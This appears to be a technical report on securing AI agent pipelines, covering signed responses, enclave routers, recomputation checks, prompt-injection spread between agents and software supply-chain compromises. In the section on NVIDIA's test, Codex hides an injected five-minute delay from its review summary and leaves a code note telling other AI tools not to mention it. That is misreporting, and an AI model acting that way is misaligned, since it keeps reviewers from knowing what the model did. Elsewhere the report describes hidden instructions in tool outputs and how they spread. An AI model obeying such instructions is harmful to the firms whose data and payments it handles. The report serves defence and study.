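*Rewriting the Response Path* proposes a scheme called sign-c. A gateway next to the model signs each answer, and a small program beside the agent, called a shim, checks the signature before the agent acts. For session s, turn t, request q and tool calls c, the gateway signs

b = ⟨s, t, H(κ(q)), H(κ(c))⟩

where H computes a hash and κ first puts the data into a standard form. The session and turn take the place of a one-time number, so the shim would reject last month's answer because it belongs to last month's session.

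The scheme needs a standard form because honest routers reformat answers. A router may put an email's subject before its recipient or add spaces, which changes the tool call's hash but not its meaning. sign-c keeps only each tool call's identifier, name and arguments, together with the reason the model stopped writing. The researchers found that signing more than this made reformatted answers from honest routers fail the check, while signing less let altered tool calls through.

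This leaves the model's ordinary prose unsigned. The reminder to the customer is safe because its text is an argument to the email tool. But if someone in the office asks the assistant which account customers should pay into, the answer is unsigned prose, so the router can change it.

The model's name in the answer is unsigned too. If a router switches to a model with a different key, the check fails. But if a provider used one key for all its models, a router could switch to a cheaper model from the same provider, and sign-c would catch this only if the hashed request included the model's name.

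The researchers installed sign-c on new-api, a widely used open-source router, and replayed 411 tampered coding answers. The shim rejected all of them. The best content filter they tried caught 30% of the larger of two sets. In a separate test with Claude Code, the router changed one function name in a bug fix for Django, a framework for building websites. The original function made text safe to display, but the replacement only marked it as safe. This brought back a known type of security flaw, yet all the unit tests passed. The shim discarded the edit when sign-c was on.

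The scheme added about 3 milliseconds to answers that took the model a median of 17.8 seconds. It wrongly rejected none of 694 honest answers, but the true rate of false rejections could still be as high as 0.4% (at 95% confidence). At that rate, an agent that makes 200 calls a day would trigger almost one false alarm daily. The test covered only reordered fields and changed spacing on one router.

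In these tests, the researchers' gateway signed the responses. In real use, the provider would have to sign them, because a router that held the key could alter a response and then sign it.

### Streams, conversions and stored answers

Models usually send an answer in small pieces as they produce it, and an agent may act on a tool call before the last piece arrives. A signature at the very end comes too late for such an agent. Guan (2026), in *AEX*, proposes a scheme that signs the whole answer, prose included, and handles streams with a chain of hashes. The chain starts from the hash of the request, and each new piece extends it:

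- piece hash i = hash of (i, piece i)
- chain i = hash of (chain i−1, piece hash i)

Editing, dropping, adding or reordering a piece changes the final value, which the provider signs. The provider can also sign intermediate values, so the customer can verify the first half of an answer before the second half arrives. An agent should still wait for a signature that covers the whole tool call before running it.

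Format conversion is harder to handle. Suppose a customer writes every request in OpenAI's format and uses a router to reach Claude. The router translates the answers, so Anthropic's signature on the original text would no longer match. sign-c might survive the translation, since both formats contain the fields it signs, but the researchers did not test this.

Guan's scheme uses signed receipts. The provider signs the original answer, the router signs a statement that it turned this answer into the delivered one, and the customer checks that the two are consistent. The customer then knows who changed the answer, but not whether the change was faithful. A router that the customer has approved as a translator could replace an account number and sign a receipt for the result. The receipt would still help an investigator later if somebody had kept the provider's original answer.

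Some routers store answers and reuse them, which Wu and colleagues count among a relay's normal functions. A one-time number prevents this by design, because a stored answer carries the number from an earlier request. A customer who wants the savings from reuse could accept stored answers to general programming questions and refuse them for anything that involves a payment.

Guan's scheme also lets customers loosen the check on the request by leaving chosen fields out of the hash, for instance so that a router can add a tracking number. If they leave out the model's name, the router can change that too. If a customer has the hash cover only a list of named fields, it also records which of them were absent, so a router can't secretly fill in an instruction field that the customer left out. Guan has tested a prototype in a local simulation but not with a real provider.

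### Getting the right key

The customer also has to know which public key belongs to the provider. If the shim got the key from the router, the router could send its own key instead and sign any answer with it. It could also remove the signature and report that the provider doesn't sign its answers. The shim therefore needs the provider's key in advance, along with a rule to reject unsigned answers. The router can still block answers, but the customer will notice.

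*Rewriting the Response Path* suggests two ways to deliver the key. The shim can fetch it directly from the provider's website, or it can come with the key built in, much as web browsers come with a list of sites that require encryption. Fetching doesn't work for customers whose network can't reach the provider, which may be why they use a router. They need the built-in key. They should get the shim from someone other than the router's operator, because a reseller who supplies an installer along with cheap access could put any key in it.

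Providers also replace their keys from time to time. Guan has them publish current keys at a fixed web address and keep old ones available long enough to verify earlier answers. Anyone can publish a valid key on their own domain, so the customer still needs a list of signers to accept.

### Routers that are meant to change the request

Some routers choose a model for each question or add their own instructions, and they keep the details secret. A strict check on the request would fail every time. *VeriRouter* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it.

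The router first commits to a private index that matches kinds of questions to models and to a private collection of texts that it may add to requests. An outside auditor reviews both. For each answer, the router then proves that it chose a model the index allows, kept the customer's messages intact, and added only texts from the collection. The provider signs the request it received and the answer it gave.

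Such proofs could help explain the thousands of extra input tokens that five relays reported in Wu and colleagues' tests. Customers still wouldn't see any hidden text, but they would know that an auditor had seen it.

The proof for choosing a model takes 21.9 seconds on average and the proof for added text takes 4.2 seconds, but customers wait only about 4.1 seconds (14%) longer per answer. This implies that an ordinary answer took about 29 seconds, so the router can presumably compute most of the proof while the model is writing. The added delay would probably be much longer for an agent whose calls normally take two seconds. It falls to 0.11 seconds if the router chooses a model only once per conversation. The scheme assumes that providers are honest and don't collude with the router.

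### A router whose operator can't read the traffic

Every scheme so far needs the provider to sign. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* proposes a router called AEGIS that works with providers as they are. A small program in an enclave handles the customers' text, while the operator's ordinary server handles accounts and billing. The protocol has six steps:

1. The operator publishes the relay program's source code, its build instructions and its measurement, which is a hash of the finished enclave image. The operator signs these and enters them in a public log.
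2. The customer reviews the code, or has a coding agent do so, then rebuilds the program and confirms that the measurement matches. A checking program on the customer's machine stores this value.
3. At the start of a session, the checking program sends the enclave a random number. It gets back a statement, signed by the hardware platform, that contains the measurement, the random number and a hash of the certificate for this connection.
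4. The checking program verifies the signature and compares the three values with those it expects. It sends no prompt and no password until they match.
5. The enclave asks the operator's server which account to use. The server names a provider and supplies a key, but it can't supply a web address. The enclave looks the address up in a list built into its code.
6. The enclave forwards the request unchanged over an encrypted connection, returns the answer unchanged and reports the number of tokens to the server for billing.

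The random number stops the operator from reusing an old statement. The certificate hash stops the operator from passing the customer a genuine enclave's statement while receiving the real traffic on an ordinary server.

Several companies, including OpenGradient, RedPill and Phala, already offer gateways that run in enclaves. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* criticises these gateways because customers can verify them only after sending their text. OpenGradient's gateway also selects providers and handles payments inside the enclave. Counted the same way, it has 10,434 lines of code for reviewers to check, compared with 1,236 in AEGIS.

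AEGIS runs on Nitro Enclaves, an Amazon cloud service. The relay added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request, compared with 3.7 milliseconds for the same program outside an enclave. The delay grew to 52 milliseconds for a 1-megabyte request and 183 milliseconds for a 4-megabyte request. Opening a session took another 12 milliseconds. Four kinds of attack that worked on an ordinary router, including altered tool calls and stolen credentials, failed on AEGIS.

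All 300 test requests to OpenAI, Google's Gemini and OpenRouter succeeded. But OpenRouter is also a router, so it could still read and change the traffic. AEGIS protects a request only until it reaches the next company. The prototype doesn't connect to a second attested router, though this is possible in principle.

To test whether customers could realistically review the code, the researchers planted ten faults in it. Claude Code found all ten, Codex found eight, and neither reported a fault in the clean version. A malicious operator would probably hide a fault more carefully, so the test is better evidence that the program is short enough to read than that a review would find a deliberate back door.

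### What the enclave leaves exposed

The operator still sees the size and timing of each encrypted piece of an answer. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* cites an attack that reconstructs text from this information. A router's operator is well placed to use that attack, since every session passes through its server and it can generate practice data with its own accounts. The enclave could pad the pieces to hide their sizes, but the prototype doesn't.

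The operator also owns the account at the provider. If the provider keeps a request history that the account owner can view, the operator can read the conversation there without attacking the enclave.

AEGIS assumes that the enclave hardware is sound, and it doesn't cover physical attacks or attacks that infer secrets from the processor's behaviour. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* cites Foreshadow, a 2018 attack in which researchers extracted keys from Intel's SGX enclaves by exploiting the way processors run some instructions ahead of time. An attacker who obtained the key that signs attestation statements could sign a statement for the expected measurement on any computer, and every customer's check would succeed.

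The danger of physical attacks depends on who has the machine. An operator who rents a Nitro enclave can't open Amazon's servers, so the customer relies on Amazon's staff and data-centre security. An operator who runs an enclave on its own hardware can take its time attaching equipment to it. An attestation statement traces back to the platform's vendor, which for Nitro is also the company that houses the machines. If the enclave runs on a processor that anyone can buy, the customer can't tell from the statement whose building the machine is in.

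### Recomputing an answer

A valid signature doesn't show that the provider ran the model correctly. Anthropic disclosed in 2025 that a bug had kept its software from choosing the most likely tokens, so that some answers to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters. The bug went undetected for weeks. Signatures would not have helped, because every faulty answer came from Anthropic. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) recounts this case and proposes a way to check the calculation itself.

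At each step, a language model scores every possible token. In a common method, the provider's software adds random noise to each score and picks the token with the highest total. It generates the noise from a starting number called a seed. If the provider and a checker use the same seed, they add the same noise and should pick the same token.

In the method that Karvonen and colleagues call Token-DiFR, the checker feeds the request and the finished answer into a trusted copy of the model. This gives the scores for every position at once, which is several times more efficient than writing the answer again. At each position the checker computes

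gap = (score + noise of the checker's token) − (score + noise of the provider's token)

where the noise is larger when the customer has asked for more varied text. The gap is zero if both picked the same token. Suppose the checker's token is "due", with a total of 2.40, and the provider's is "paid", with 2.39. A small rounding difference could explain a gap of 0.01. If the provider claims a token whose total is −3, the gap is 5.4, and rounding is no longer a plausible explanation.

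Even an honest provider's results differ slightly from the checker's. Computers round as they add, so the order of the additions affects the result, and that order depends on the chip and on how many other requests it is handling. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which a large model gave 80 different answers to one prompt over 1,000 runs, with randomness switched off. In their own tests, the provider and checker picked the same token more than 98% of the time.

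They therefore average the gaps over many tokens. About 300 tokens were enough to detect a model that the provider had compressed to 4 bits per number, which makes it cheaper to run. Detecting a subtler form of compression took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

*EigenAI* (2026) tries to avoid rounding differences by fixing the software, the seed and the type of chip. Two machines with Nvidia H100 chips gave identical results in all 10,000 runs. Results from an older chip, the A100, differed very slightly, so a checker who wants an exact match needs the same type of chip as the provider.

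Without a shared seed, a checker can only test whether the answer is plausible for that model. Detecting faults such as compression this way takes five to ten times as much text. A dishonest provider can also defeat a simple version of the test by adjusting a compressed model's randomness until its average looks right. Customers can avoid the problem by sending test questions with randomness switched off, which already works for openly available models.

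Karvonen and colleagues also describe a faster check, Activation-DiFR, in which the provider sends compressed values from inside the model along with the answer. Two tokens are enough to detect 4-bit compression of the model. But this method doesn't check how the provider chose the tokens, so a provider could write a false account number itself, run the text through the correct model and send the genuine internal values.

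All of these checks require a trusted copy of the model. For an open model, the customer can obtain a copy or pay another firm to run the check. For GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, only the company that made the model, or someone it trusts with a copy, could repeat the calculation. Zero-knowledge proofs could remove this requirement in principle, but one system that Karvonen and colleagues cite needs 803 seconds for each step of a fairly small model, or about 18 days for an answer of 2,000 tokens. *VeriRouter*'s proofs are much faster because they cover only the router's work.

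Recomputation is better at catching lasting faults than single acts of fraud. A customer who rechecks 1% of answers will find a compressed model fairly soon, but has a 99% chance of missing the one answer in which a router changed an account number. Rechecking that answer would probably expose the change, because the model would have been almost certain of each correct digit. But the checker would need to know exactly what the model had received, because if the router had added hidden instructions, unaltered answers could look wrong too. If the provider checks the answer before sending it, a router can still alter it afterwards, as Wu and colleagues point out.

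### Who signs today

According to *Rewriting the Response Path* (May 2026), providers attach nothing to their responses that would let a customer verify where an answer came from. The researchers reported the problem to affected companies, including Anthropic, and proposed a fix. Signing wouldn't require a new message format, since a provider could put the signature in an extra header and publish its key on its website. Until providers sign their responses, customers can use an attested gateway or models that a host runs inside enclaves, though the second option limits them to the models the host offers.

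A signature would also make a customer's own records more useful. Liu and colleagues tested a customer-side log that keeps every answer and can't be edited later. Such a log shows what the customer received, but not what the provider sent. A valid provider signature on each entry would let the log show both.

Tool results have the same gap, since MCP itself doesn't check message integrity. For a hosted connector that the assistant contacts directly, encryption already shows which server sent the invoices, so a signature would mainly give the firm evidence for a later dispute. A signature would protect more if the firm sent its tool traffic through a gateway that could alter the results.

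A signed tool result would need to cover the tool's name, its arguments, the result, a one-time number and the time. If the signature didn't cover the arguments, a gateway could return one customer's invoices in response to a query about another, and the signature would still be valid. A signature would add little for the email tool, which runs on the firm's own machine. The postmark-mcp server's confirmations were all accurate, and it could have signed every one, so signatures would not have exposed the compromise.

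Signing is more developed in payments. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) lets shopping agents buy things for their users. The merchant signs the final contents of the cart, and both the purchase approval and the payment authorisation contain a hash of that signed cart. If an attacker tries to use the authorisation for a different cart, the hash won't match and the check will fail.

### A valid signature on a false invoice

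AP2 does not sign the information that leads an agent to choose a purchase, such as product data, MCP tool results and messages between agents. An attacker who changes any of this information may not need to forge a signature, because the agent can prepare the wrong payment and a valid signature will then authorise it. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 48 threats to the protocol and rates eight of them as high risk in at least one type of deployment. Aviv and colleagues demonstrated attacks for all eight on a testbed they built because no complete public deployment was available.

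The accounts office would have the same problem with its connector. An intruder who controlled the connector, as GitGuardian showed was possible at Smithery, could put a thief's account number in an invoice and sign it with the connector's real key. An enclave router would deliver that invoice to the model unchanged. The provider would sign a tool call that copied the number, and anyone who recomputed the answer from the same invoice would get the same number. Guan acknowledges that a valid signature from a malicious signer shows only who signed.

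Moving the connector's key to separate hardware would stop the intruder from copying it, but the hijacked server could still request signatures for false invoices. Running the connector in an enclave would help more, because an intruder who replaced its code would change the measurement. The intruder would then have to exploit a flaw in the approved code or change the account number in the accounting system before the connector read it.

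The firm can protect the account number more simply, by storing its own bank details separately and comparing every reminder with them before the email tool sends it. It can't check the amounts and due dates this way because it has no separate copy of them.

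## Poisoned tool outputs passed from agent to agent

The accounts office can catch a false account number by comparing each reminder with its own bank details. But other agents may use the same invoices without this check. One might prepare the firm's cash forecast, and another might send a monthly statement to a partner company. A bad tool result can therefore cause harm well beyond the application that originally called the tool.

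Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, work through a hypothetical case. Agents at many organisations use a popular community-run server that offers tools such as a market data feed. An attacker slips a routine-looking update into one of the tools or takes over the server. The tool still returns the data that agents expect, but it adds hidden instructions, for example to send a copy of the agent's context to an outside address. With the market data feed, the attack might go like this:

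1. An analyst's agent asks for the day's prices and gets the correct prices plus the hidden text.
2. The agent may obey the text itself. Or it may write a summary of the prices that still contains the instructions.
3. The summary goes to a colleague's agent, a customer-facing agent and an agent at a partner organisation, none of which has ever connected to the server.
4. Each of these agents may obey the instructions, pass them on, or do both.

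Reid and colleagues suppose that the same instructions could be running at dozens of organisations within hours. The partner could have vetted every tool it uses and still receive the instructions, because the server was not one of those tools. The second step is the weakest part of the scenario, because a summary is supposed to leave things out and a good summary of market prices has no reason to mention an outside address.

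### Instructions and falsehoods

Hidden instructions spread from agent to agent only if they remain in each summary and the next model follows them. Reid and colleagues recommend removing or isolating any part of a tool's output that looks like an instruction.

The server could instead return a wrong price, which such a filter would miss, as it would a false account number. The summary will probably keep the price because the reader wanted to know it. However, the false price reaches only the recipients who would have received the true one, and the attacker has to profit from whatever they do with it. Instructions, by contrast, can direct an agent to use any tool it has and to pass the instructions on.

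### Instructions that spread through shared files

Lee and Tiwari showed in 2024 that instructions can spread between models, which they called prompt infection. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025) summarises their finding that one compromised agent could infect others through ordinary messages, much as an epidemic spreads. Models have changed a great deal since then, so newer experiments are a better guide to the present risk.

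*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tests assistants that never communicate directly. In each simulation, every user has an assistant with its own memory, and the assistants read and write files only when their users ask. The researchers planted an instruction in one file and tracked which assistants adopted its goal. The goals ranged from promoting a soft drink to repeatedly running an attacker's software. The first hop is from the planted file to an assistant that reads it, and each later hop is from one assistant to another through a newly written file.

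| Model | Assistants that took up the goal | Runs that reached hop 1 | Hop 2 | Hop 3 | Hop 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 80% | 57% | 40% | 24% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 78% | 67% | 61% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 99% | 92% | 88% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 100% | 93% | 93% | 76% |

These are averages over 36 workflows with 3 to 12 assistants each. For some models, the figures for later hops are too low because the simulation often ended while the instruction was still spreading. Correcting for this, the researchers estimate that 85% of DeepSeek's chains would have reached hop 7. Luna's chains usually died out on their own, with about half lost every two hops.

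An assistant that read an affected file took up the goal in 69% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. But only 18% to 55% of the files read by unaffected assistants contained the goal, largely because affected assistants often wrote new files without it. The spread therefore depended heavily on how often people read the affected files. In three larger simulations with 30 assistants each, 53% of the affected assistants passed the goal to nobody, while the most active 20% caused 69% of the transmissions. One file directly affected 14 readers over 41 time steps. Clearing the assistants' memories would not have ended that outbreak, because the file was still circulating. A shared tool server could be even harder to contain, since an attacker who controls it can add a fresh copy of the instructions to every answer.

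The researchers gave their attack considerable help. The main version relied on an outside service, run by the attacker, to restore the instruction's full wording in each new file. A firm that lets its agents contact only approved addresses would block that service. The researchers also tuned the wording for each model, which took 4,002 test jobs for Luna. They gave up on Grok 4.6 after 571 jobs because of the cost.

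They also tried a classifier that checks each new memory, before the assistant saves it, for instructions that seem to come from someone other than the user. It flagged every affected memory from the main attack, along with 4 of 24 harmless ones. The attackers in this test had not tried to evade it.

### How the network affects the spread

In *Mind Viruses* (2026), Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues studied teams of six coding agents. They gave one agent a belief and told it to spread that belief by messaging the others. They counted another agent as infected only if its notes at the end clearly advocated the belief. The idea that AI should dominate humans spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Harmless beliefs generally spread more easily.

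When the first agent could message only one other agent, which could message the rest, the belief rarely spread past that second agent. This may be partly because Papadopoulos and colleagues had refined the messages on teams where every agent could message every other. A brief warning in the agents' standing instructions stopped nearly all of the spread.

A mundane false claim about the work can spread much further. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted an outdated notice about a change of data source in one agent's standing instructions. They tested six common frameworks for building teams of agents, and in five of them every agent ended up relying on the notice. Some of these teams had an agent whose job was to review the others' work.

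In teams with a central manager, an error that Xie and colleagues planted with the manager reached every agent, while one planted with a worker reached 15.9% of agents in one framework and 9.7% in another. A firm with such a team would therefore be safer if a worker called the market data server and the manager received only the fields it needed.

Xie and colleagues describe the spread with a formula. If sᵢ(t) is the chance that agent i relies on the falsehood in round t, then

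sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) [1 − ∏(1 − β sⱼ(t))]

The product covers every agent j whose output agent i reads. β is the chance that an affected agent passes the falsehood to a given reader in one round, and δ is the chance that an affected agent drops it. For teams in which agents broadcast to one another, the best fit was β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025. An agent that reads the output of one affected agent therefore has a 37% chance of adopting the falsehood in that round. With three affected agents, the chance is 1 − 0.63³, or about 75%, even if all three got the falsehood from the same tool result. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same danger, in which agents use one another's outputs as premises and repetition reinforces a claim that nobody has verified.

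The result for the five frameworks probably overstates the risk from tool outputs, since agents have more reason to trust their standing instructions than what a tool returns. Xie and colleagues also inserted false claims through ordinary messages, which is closer to what a compromised tool can do. In the LangChain framework, a false claim alone affected the final result in at most 3.3% of runs on any of three sets of tasks. When the claim came with a false appeal to authority, such as company policy, it affected the result in 85% to 97% of runs. The low figure is not very reassuring, because an attacker who controls a tool can choose the wording.

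### Agents that all read the same false passage

Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, tested the effect of falsehoods in systems with no deceptive agents. They gave three open models questions about facts, common sense and morality, and sometimes added a passage that supported a wrong answer. A relevant false passage lowered a single agent's accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points. Irrelevant text usually lowered it by no more than 6 points.

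They then had three agents debate each question. For comparison, they took the majority of three separate answers from a model, with the same number of false passages. When one of the three had read the false passage, debate was no better than the simple majority, and on moral questions it was 7 to 12 points worse when the agents voted. The other two agents had protected the group by outnumbering the misinformed one.

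The misinformed agent disagreed more often than other dissenters but was no more persuasive. Other agents adopted its answer in 24% to 62% of cases when it spoke last, but in at most 17% when it spoke first.

When every agent consults the same compromised server, there is no honest majority. In the experiment, groups of three agents that had all read the false passage scored 16 to 45 points below a single agent that had not. Debate recovered some accuracy, up to 24 points under voting, compared with three separate misinformed answers. Still, a firm that adds two agents to check the first gains much less than it might expect if all three query the same server.

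Warning the agents in one sentence that the extra information might be unreliable recovered up to 18 points of accuracy when they voted on an answer, with no significant loss when the information was true. Adding an agent that listed unsupported claims after the others had answered, but before the vote, never improved accuracy.

These numbers may not apply directly to tools. The debates used only passages that two other models had judged effective at supporting the wrong answer, so typical errors would do less damage. But the warning may also work less well for tool results. A model warned about a passage on history can fall back on what it learned in training, but it learned nothing there about a customer's invoice. A warning could make the accounts assistant hesitate without helping it find the right account number.

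### Why a summary hides its source

A language model writes a summary as new text, using everything in its context. Unlike a copied file, which can carry a record of its origin, the summary contains no reliable record of which earlier sentence led to which new one. For example, "The server reports a price of 104" may become "the price is 104", and the next agent receives it with only a trusted agent listed as the source. A signature on the server's original response would not match the summary's new wording.

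The falsehood may affect the summary without appearing in it. Suppose the server wrongly reports that a supplier has raised its prices, and the analyst's agent recommends a different supplier without giving the reason. Searching the recommendation for the false claim would find nothing, though the recommendation depends on it. Xie and colleagues therefore count an agent as affected if its conclusion relies on the falsehood, whether or not the agent repeats it.

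Asking each agent to cite its sources helps a human reader, but the model also writes the citations, so it may name the wrong source or leave one out. If three agents each cite another agent's summary of the same tool result, their citations may also look like three independent confirmations of that result.

Rewriting can also protect the next agent. Reid and colleagues recommend rephrasing messages between agents to disrupt hidden instructions, although in their example the instructions survive a summary. *AgentWorm* (2026), a study of attacks that copy themselves between agents, reports that when a model rewrites the instructions, searches for the exact text miss them, but the rewriting also degrades them, which limits how far they spread. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, 98% of the DeepSeek assistants adopted the goal, but only 71% also kept enough of the instruction to spread it. Rephrasing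 protects much less against a false price, because a good paraphrase keeps the numbers.

### The change that Codex left out of its summary

A summary can also mislead the person who is supposed to check an agent's work. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test with OpenAI's Codex. NVIDIA's security team wrote a malicious library and a small program that used it, then asked Codex to change the program's greeting. When the library ran during the build, it altered a file of project instructions that Codex treats as trusted. Codex then added a five-minute delay to the program and did not mention it in the summary for reviewers. It also left a note in the code to discourage other AI tools from mentioning the delay.

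According to the AI-generated summary at the top of NVIDIA's post, OpenAI concluded that this does not significantly raise the risk beyond that of any compromised dependency. That is largely right about what the attacker can do at first. The library already ran in the build environment and was part of the finished program, so it could have caused the delay without Codex. NVIDIA also acknowledges that the attacker must already be able to run code.

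The reply is less convincing about what happens afterwards. If the firm later removes the library, that removes any delay inside it, but not one that Codex wrote into the firm's own program. Code that an agent wrote under the library's influence could also reach customers, even if the library itself was used only for testing and never did. In NVIDIA's test, the agent had no internet access, which limits what malicious code can send out, but the altered program still left the isolated environment as the agent's finished work.

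Leaving the delay out of the summary also made it harder to find. A reviewer who read the list of changed lines could have caught it, but one who relied on the summary would have approved the code believing it contained only a new greeting. After removing a malicious package, a firm should therefore check the code its agents wrote while the package was installed.

### Labels that follow the data

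A more reliable record of origin has to be kept outside the text. Information-flow tracking does this by attaching a label to each piece of data when it enters the system. Reid and colleagues call it taint tracing and list it as a way to find the source of a compromise. A system can also use the labels to block actions, with three rules:

1. Every input gets a label that names its source.
2. Anything produced from several inputs gets all of their labels.
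3. Before a sensitive action, software outside the model checks the labels on the data and on everything that influenced the decision to act.

In the market data example, the server's response gets the label "market server". The analyst's agent summarises the response, so the summary gets the same label, however much the agent changes the wording. A colleague's agent reads the summary and proposes to send its context to an outside address. The firm's rule for sending data outside forbids decisions that depend on the market server, so the software blocks the message without having to detect the hidden instruction.

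Nobody can say which parts of the context influenced a model's answer, so the safe assumption is that all of them did. After an agent reads one untrusted result, everything it writes in that session is labeled untrusted, including an accurate price summary for a client. The software would block that summary too, or stop and ask a person.

The reduction in completed tasks depends on the agent's work. As an invented example, suppose an agent has a 20% chance of reading an untrusted source at each of five steps. About 67% of its jobs (1 − 0.8⁵) will then have an untrusted label by the end. If half of those jobs finish with a sensitive action, about a third of all jobs will stop for approval. People who have to approve that many jobs may soon do so without looking.

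A firm can limit this problem by having one agent choose the actions and another read the untrusted text. The first agent plans the work using only the user's request. The second, which has no tools, reads the server's response and returns only a price and a date, and ordinary code checks that the price is a number. The planning agent never sees the rest of the response. The price is still labeled as untrusted and can still be false, but a number can't contain an instruction to send an email. This arrangement does not suit jobs in which untrusted text has to influence the agent's actions, such as when a user asks an agent to do whatever a customer's email requests.

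Labels also have to stay attached when data moves to another organisation. If the analyst's agent emails its summary to a partner, the partner's system receives plain text unless both firms use compatible labels. Reid and colleagues therefore place taint tracing in the infrastructure that organisations share. Without such infrastructure, the partner can still label everything in the email as coming from the analyst's firm and block sensitive actions that depend on the email's contents, but it can't trace the price back to the server.

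Xie and colleagues' software tracks individual claims instead of whole messages. It splits each message into statements and compares them with statements it has already confirmed. It lets matching statements through and blocks contradictory ones. Depending on the settings, it either checks uncertain statements or passes them on with a warning. This can preserve the useful parts of a message that also contains a falsehood. In their tests, the method kept the falsehood out of the final result in at least 89% of runs. Unlike a fixed rule about labels, the method relies on language models to judge evidence, and they can make mistakes.

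### When the compromised tool has a trusted label

The tracking software depends on somebody deciding which sources to trust. The accounts office could label its invoice connector as untrusted, but every payment reminder uses invoice data, so the software would stop every reminder for approval. The firm will therefore probably label the connector as trusted. If an intruder later takes it over, a false account number or a hidden instruction will pass every check, even though the software is working correctly, because the label is out of date.

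The software by Xie and colleagues has the same weakness, because it accepts evidence from designated verification tools. An attacker who controlled one of those tools could use it to confirm a false statement. The software might then block the true statement for contradicting the confirmed one.

Scanning a tool before trusting it gives only weak assurance. In *MalTool*, Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) built 1,300 malicious tools and added harmful functions to 5,727 real ones. They found that general malware detectors and scanners made for agent tools missed many harmful tools and flagged many harmless ones. Even a perfect scan of a tool's code can't show whether the data it later returns will be true.

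A firm can limit the damage by trusting each tool only for a particular purpose. It might accept prices from the market server but never let the server's output determine who receives a message. A hijacked server could still report a false price, but it could not send the firm's data to a stranger. Labels also help after a hijacking. If the firm learned that an intruder had taken over the invoice connector, it could use the connector's label to find every reminder, forecast and statement that had used the connector's data.

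## How the compromises were found, and how long it took

Labels on data help a firm trace the damage from a hijacked connector, but only after somebody discovers the hijacking. Among the six cases below, the quickest discovery took about 11 minutes. It involved Tensorlake, a cloud platform where developers run AI agents and the code those agents write. On 8 October 2026, attackers published a malicious version of its software development kit (SDK), the npm package that connects an application to the platform.

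| Compromise | Who noticed | What gave it away | How long it was live | How consumers heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift, August 2025 | Unclear | Unclear | At least 12 days | Notices from Salesloft and an advisory from Google |
| postmark-mcp, September 2025 | Koi | A change in the tool's behaviour, flagged by Koi's software | About eight days | Public posts by Koi and Postmark |
| Cline, February 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | About eight hours | Cline's advisory and a deprecation mark on npm |
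| LiteLLM, March 2026 | FutureSearch | A crash on one of its machines | 2 hours and 32 minutes | Notices from LiteLLM and PyPI |
| Tensorlake, October 2026 | Socket | Its check of the new release | Perhaps a few hours | Public warnings from Socket and others |
| Claude Code extension, October 2026 | Phorion, according to press reports | Suspicious activity on users' computers | About 11 hours | Cursor's notice, with direct contact planned |

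The table includes Phorion mainly because *В расширение Claude Code для Cursor внедрили троян для удалённого доступа* (2026) reports that Phorion's specialists were the first to see the suspicious activity. Cursor dated its own notice 29 October, a day before Phorion published, according to menow.fr's *Claude Code : deux versions piégées sur Cursor*. Cursor may therefore have had an early warning from Phorion or found the problem independently.

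In the four cases with a named finder, neither the genuine tool's maker nor an agent using the tool discovered the compromise. Only one of the four finders, FutureSearch, was an ordinary user, and it found the problem because the malware had a bug. None of the four discoveries began with someone spotting a mistake in a tool's answer. Makers do sometimes notice a compromise, as Mittwald did eight days after the attacker exploited its server.

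The table leaves out every compromise that nobody has discovered, so it doesn't show that false answers are rare. If attackers compromised 50 tools noisily and 50 quietly, and defenders discovered 90% of the noisy cases but only 10% of the quiet ones, a list of known cases would contain 45 noisy compromises and 5 quiet ones. The durations are biased too, since a compromise that has gone unnoticed for two years isn't in the table.

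### From detection to removal

Antipov (2026), in *Shai-Hulud прошёл через парадный вход. Официальный Tensorlake стал червём*, reports that Socket detected the malicious Tensorlake version about 11 minutes after its release. The code ran during installation, so anyone who installed that version before it was detected had already run the code. The package averages about 12,000 downloads a week, or 71 an hour. At that rate, it would have been downloaded about 13 times in the first 11 minutes and 210 times in three hours, though some of those downloads would have been of older versions or by scanners.

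How long the version stayed on npm is less certain. *Shai-Hulud Worm Steals AI Credentials via Tensorlake npm* (Cross, 2026) gives the time as "only a few hours", but the article is not very reliable. It dates the first appearance of Shai-Hulud, the worm inside the package, to August 2026, although *Compromised jscrambler 8.14.0 npm Release Drops Rust Infostealer During Install* (The Hacker News, 2026) had already mentioned the worm in July.

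Tensorlake isolates the agents that run on its platform, but this did not protect its customers. Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026) notes that developers install the SDK on their own workstations and build machines. The worm searched those machines for cloud keys, publishing tokens and the settings of AI coding tools. It could then use a stolen npm token to publish infected versions of the victim's packages.

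Checking the build record would not have helped either. Antipov cites StepSecurity's finding that the malicious files entered Tensorlake's main code branch through a maintainer's account. The project's normal workflow then published them with a valid attestation.

With postmark-mcp, the gap between detection and removal may have been much longer. Koi says its software caught the backdoor "the moment" version 1.0.16 introduced it, yet the package stayed on npm for about another week. If Koi is right, most of the exposure came after the detection. However, Koi doesn't give a date for the detection, and its researchers still had to examine the code and contact the developer.

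Flagging a malicious package early protects users only if their installers act on the flag. Datadog Security Labs describes a free program called Supply-Chain Firewall that blocks packages already known to be malicious when users install them with npm or pip, Python's installer.

### Scanning new releases

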